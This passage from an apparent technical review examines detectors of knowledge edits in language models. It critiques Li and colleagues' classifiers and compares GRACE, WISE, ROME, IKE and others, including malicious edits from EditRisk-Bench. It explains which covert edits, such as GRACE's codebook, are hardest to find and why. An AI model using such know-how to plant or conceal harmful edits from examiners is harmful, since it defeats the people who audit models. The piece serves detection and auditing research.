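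Five of the eight detectors are standard classifiers whose input is the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token. The other three use only what an examiner could get by querying a service. All three process the prompt and answer with BERT, a small language model, and two also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.745. F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's labels that are right, with recall, the share of cases that it finds. They count 92 trials, although three editors, four models and eight detectors make 96. The best hidden-state classifier was logistic regression, and the best output classifier was the one that reads the token probabilities in sequence. Their F1 scores were:

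| Model | GRACE, hidden states | FT-M, hidden states | UnKE, hidden states | GRACE, outputs | FT-M, outputs | UnKE, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.762 | 0.861 | 0.818 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.816 | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.825 | 0.767 | 0.830 | 0.790 | 0.809 | 0.756 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.802 | 0.837 | 0.782 |

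Taken at face value, GRACE is about as easy to detect as the two weight editors. Detection from hidden states averages 0.813 for GRACE over the four models, compared with 0.816 for FT-M and 0.826 for UnKE. Detection from outputs averages 0.789 for GRACE, level with UnKE and below FT-M's 0.831. The scores depend more on the classifier than on the editor. On GRACE, the weakest hidden-state classifier, AdaBoost, averages only 0.54.

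Li and colleagues focus on the type of edit partly because they think that, with the original weights available, "determining whether the model has been edited is trivial". This is true of FT-M and UnKE. For GRACE, the third editor in their experiments, it is true only if the comparison includes added tensors, such as a `values` tensor, and the code that uses them. The weights that the four GRACE models share with the original would be identical to it, despite 1,157 edits in each model.

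### What the classifiers probably recognized

A classifier can score well on the dataset without detecting any edit. Five of the six labels describe a prompt's subject. "Are straight people allowed to wear pink?" belongs under bias whether or not someone has edited the answer, and the hidden state reflects the subject either way. A classifier can separate edited from unedited prompts using differences between their sources. Li and colleagues took most of the harmful edits from AdvBench and had GPT-4o write the questions, but they drew the unedited prompts from two other datasets.

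Paraphrased prompts can test this explanation. GRACE made the models give the inserted answer to at least 98% of the original prompts but only 3% to 4% of the paraphrases. Its router must therefore have stayed off for most of the paraphrases, which leaves the hidden states identical to those of the unedited model. If the classifiers had relied on GRACE's replacement vectors, their scores should have fallen sharply. Instead, logistic regression scored 0.829, 0.835, 0.806 and 0.794 on the paraphrases, in the order of the table above, and two of these scores were higher than on the original prompts.

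UnKE's edits had almost no effect on two of the models. In GPT2-XL, reliability was 0.014 both before and after editing, yet logistic regression still scored 0.809. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces too. Failed UnKE edits could do so, because UnKE changes weights even when the answer stays the same. But such traces cannot explain the results on the GRACE paraphrases, where the layer computes exactly what it did before editing.

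Classifiers trained on one editor were also tested on another. In Llama-2-13B, where UnKE had mostly failed, a logistic regression trained on UnKE scored 0.822 on GRACE, compared with 0.816 for one trained on GRACE itself.

The clearest evidence comes from applying the GRACE-trained classifiers to unedited models, where the right label for every prompt is "non-edited". Li and colleagues report recall averaged over six labels. Five of those labels contribute zero in this test, so multiplying the average by six gives the share of prompts that the classifier labeled correctly.

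| Model without edits | Average recall, logistic regression | Prompts labelled correctly | Prompts wrongly labelled as edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.030 | 18% | 82% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.030 | 18% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.046 | 28% | 72% |
| GPT2-XL | 0.047 | 28% | 72% |

Prompts intended for editing make up 81% of the dataset. If this test used the same mix, a classifier that recognized only which part of the dataset a prompt came from would label about 81% of the prompts as edited on any model, edited or not. The results for GRACE are close to that.

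One FT-M classifier did much better. It was trained on the outputs of the edited Llama-3.1-8B, and when Li and colleagues tested it on the unedited model, it labelled about 99% of prompts correctly. It had evidently learned something about the edits, probably that fine-tuning makes the model assign unusually high probabilities to its answers. In the paper's printed examples, the answer's first token has a probability of about 0.99 for the two FT-M edits and between 0.06 and 0.10 for the three GRACE edits. These five examples are weak evidence, and all of them were misclassified, but they suggest that GRACE edits lack this sign of overconfidence.

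Two human assessors reviewed 20 predictions for each model and editor and mostly agreed with the classifier on GRACE. Li and colleagues had selected only correct predictions for this check, so it does not measure false alarms.

### Weight editors and edits in the prompt

*Has this Fact been Edited?* includes the control that the GRACE experiments lack. The detector is an AdaBoost classifier that reads the last hidden state and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It has only two labels, edited and unedited, with equal numbers of each. The researchers trained it on 126 facts from each edited model, then trained another on the same facts in the unedited model. If the prompts alone gave the answer away, the second classifier would do well too. On GPT-J, the F1 scores were:

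| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| ROME | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| MEMIT | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| MALMEN | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Without edits, the classifier did no better than guessing, so its success on the edited models must come from the edits. ROME and MEMIT calculate their weight changes directly and were the easiest to detect. MEND and MALMEN use a second network to generate the changes, which disturbs the hidden states less. In a separate test with classifiers on different layers, the hidden states for ROME and MEMIT became informative only at or shortly after the edited layers, which also supports the conclusion that the signal comes from the edits. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on their classifiers but left out the layers before the edit, where a high score would have shown that a classifier was relying on the prompt.

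Detection scores depend partly on how similar the unedited facts are to the edited ones. When each edited fact had an unedited counterpart with the same answer, the F1 for MEMIT on ZsRE fell from 0.89 to 0.71. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin is harder to distinguish from a true fact about someone born in Berlin.

The study did not include GRACE, and its design would not have worked for GRACE because the researchers kept only edits that succeeded on a paraphrase. At the rates Li and colleagues measured, 28 to 44 of 1,000 GRACE edits would pass, but the training set requires 63 edited facts.

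*EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark of malicious edits from May 2026, extends the comparison to edits in the prompt. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier on GPT2-XL and report high accuracy for ROME and MEMIT. They could also detect IKE's edits from output probabilities alone. An edit can therefore leave a detectable sign outside the base weights. However, the classifiers needed training on each editor and transferred poorly to other editors.

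Their discussion of detection omits WISE, which they group with the in-context editors although it trains a copy of a matrix. This omission is important because WISE had the strongest effect and the fewest side effects in their editing tests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it succeeded on 100% of edits with a locality of 100%, compared with 60% and 64% for IKE. Their success in detecting IKE may not carry over to an editor that leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

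Mao and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks after five edits and found little change. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 62.2% to 61.1% after ROME inserted misinformation, and stayed at 62.2% with IKE. The IKE score did not vary between runs, which suggests that the benchmark was run without the IKE prompt. The score might change more if a publisher left that prompt in place.

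### Finding a prompt that touches the edit

All the classifiers of hidden states and outputs start from a list of prompts that includes the edited facts. Youssef and colleagues call it highly impractical to assume that such a list is available, and they built EditScope to avoid needing one. But EditScope needs a changed weight matrix, and GRACE leaves the base weights untouched. Anyone examining a GRACE model therefore has to rely on detectors that need the right prompts, which GRACE's narrow radii make especially hard to find.

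The results from Li and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many rewordings an examiner would need to trigger a GRACE edit. GRACE models gave the inserted answer to 2.8–4.4% of paraphrases, compared with 0.8–2.4% for the unedited models, so the codebook accounts for about 2% of answers. If each rewording had an independent 2% chance of triggering the edit, an examiner who had guessed the right fact would need about 35 wordings for a 50% chance of success and about 150 for a 95% chance. Rewordings of one question resemble each other, so many edits would probably take more.

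An examiner with no particular fact in mind might start from a list of 100,000 facts. At 35 wordings each, the examiner would need 3.5 million prompts for an even chance of triggering any one edit on the list. Averaged over all editors and models, the best output classifier labelled about 31 of the roughly 82 unedited test prompts as edited, or 37%. At that rate, 3.5 million prompts would produce about 1.3 million false alarms, making a real hit hard to find.

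An examiner who has the claimed base model can avoid the false alarms by running both models on every prompt and keeping only the prompts for which the hidden states differ. This comparison needs no classifier, but it doesn't make the right prompt easier to find. Searching for WISE edits is far more practical, because most rewordings trigger them.

Classifiers also need labelled examples of edits. An examiner can produce these by editing a copy of the base model, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* found little improvement beyond about 50 examples. Choosing the editor is harder. Logistic regressions that Li and colleagues trained on FT-M edits averaged an F1 of only 0.33 on GRACE edits. Even with the right editor, the choice of facts can affect detection. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, a classifier trained on MALMEN edits from ZsRE scored 0.26 on GPT-J when the test edits came from CounterFact,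 while ROME classifiers performed well across datasets.

Someone with the files can usually identify the editor from its code, but by then they already know that the model contains a codebook. A classifier is more useful when the model is available only through a service. *Has this Fact been Edited?* found that classifiers usually work nearly as well with the top ten probabilities as with the top 1,000, and according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek report the top 20. Someone examining a service still has to guess both the editor and the prompts.

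### Switching the added module off

With the files, the examiner can test the module directly by running the same prompts under three settings:

| Setting | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Every input gets the original layer's output | Every input goes through W |
| Router active | Inputs inside a radius get a stored value | Inputs above the threshold go through W′ |
| Always on | Every input gets the nearest stored value | Every input goes through W′ |

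If a prompt gives different results in the first two settings, it triggers an edit for ordinary users. The third setting is for finding edits when the examiner doesn't know the exact wording. In GRACE, the examiner can select it by making every radius enormous. Unlike the large default radii that Wang and colleagues tried, these will not shrink, because the editing is over. A paraphrase then returns the inserted answer if the nearest key, at any distance, belongs to the right edit.

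The nearest key will often be wrong, and unrelated questions will also return stored answers. The examiner should therefore treat an answer from the third setting as a lead, find the question it belongs to, and ask that question with the router active. This test requires the keys, which an ordinary state-dict export leaves out.

The first setting would also provide the missing control for the GRACE classifiers. Li and colleagues trained them with the codebook on and tested them with it off, in the unedited models. They did not report training and testing new classifiers with the codebook off throughout. If logistic regression still averaged about 0.81 in that control, its score would not depend on GRACE. The experiment would require only one more run of each model on the 1,432 prompts.

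*Has this Fact been Edited?* excludes editors that add a module, so it doesn't compare a model with the module on and off either. Singh's deletion experiment with INLAY is close to such a test, but it was designed to measure how well a router chooses, and Singh had made the edits himself. When a model is offered as a service, only the operator can switch the module off.
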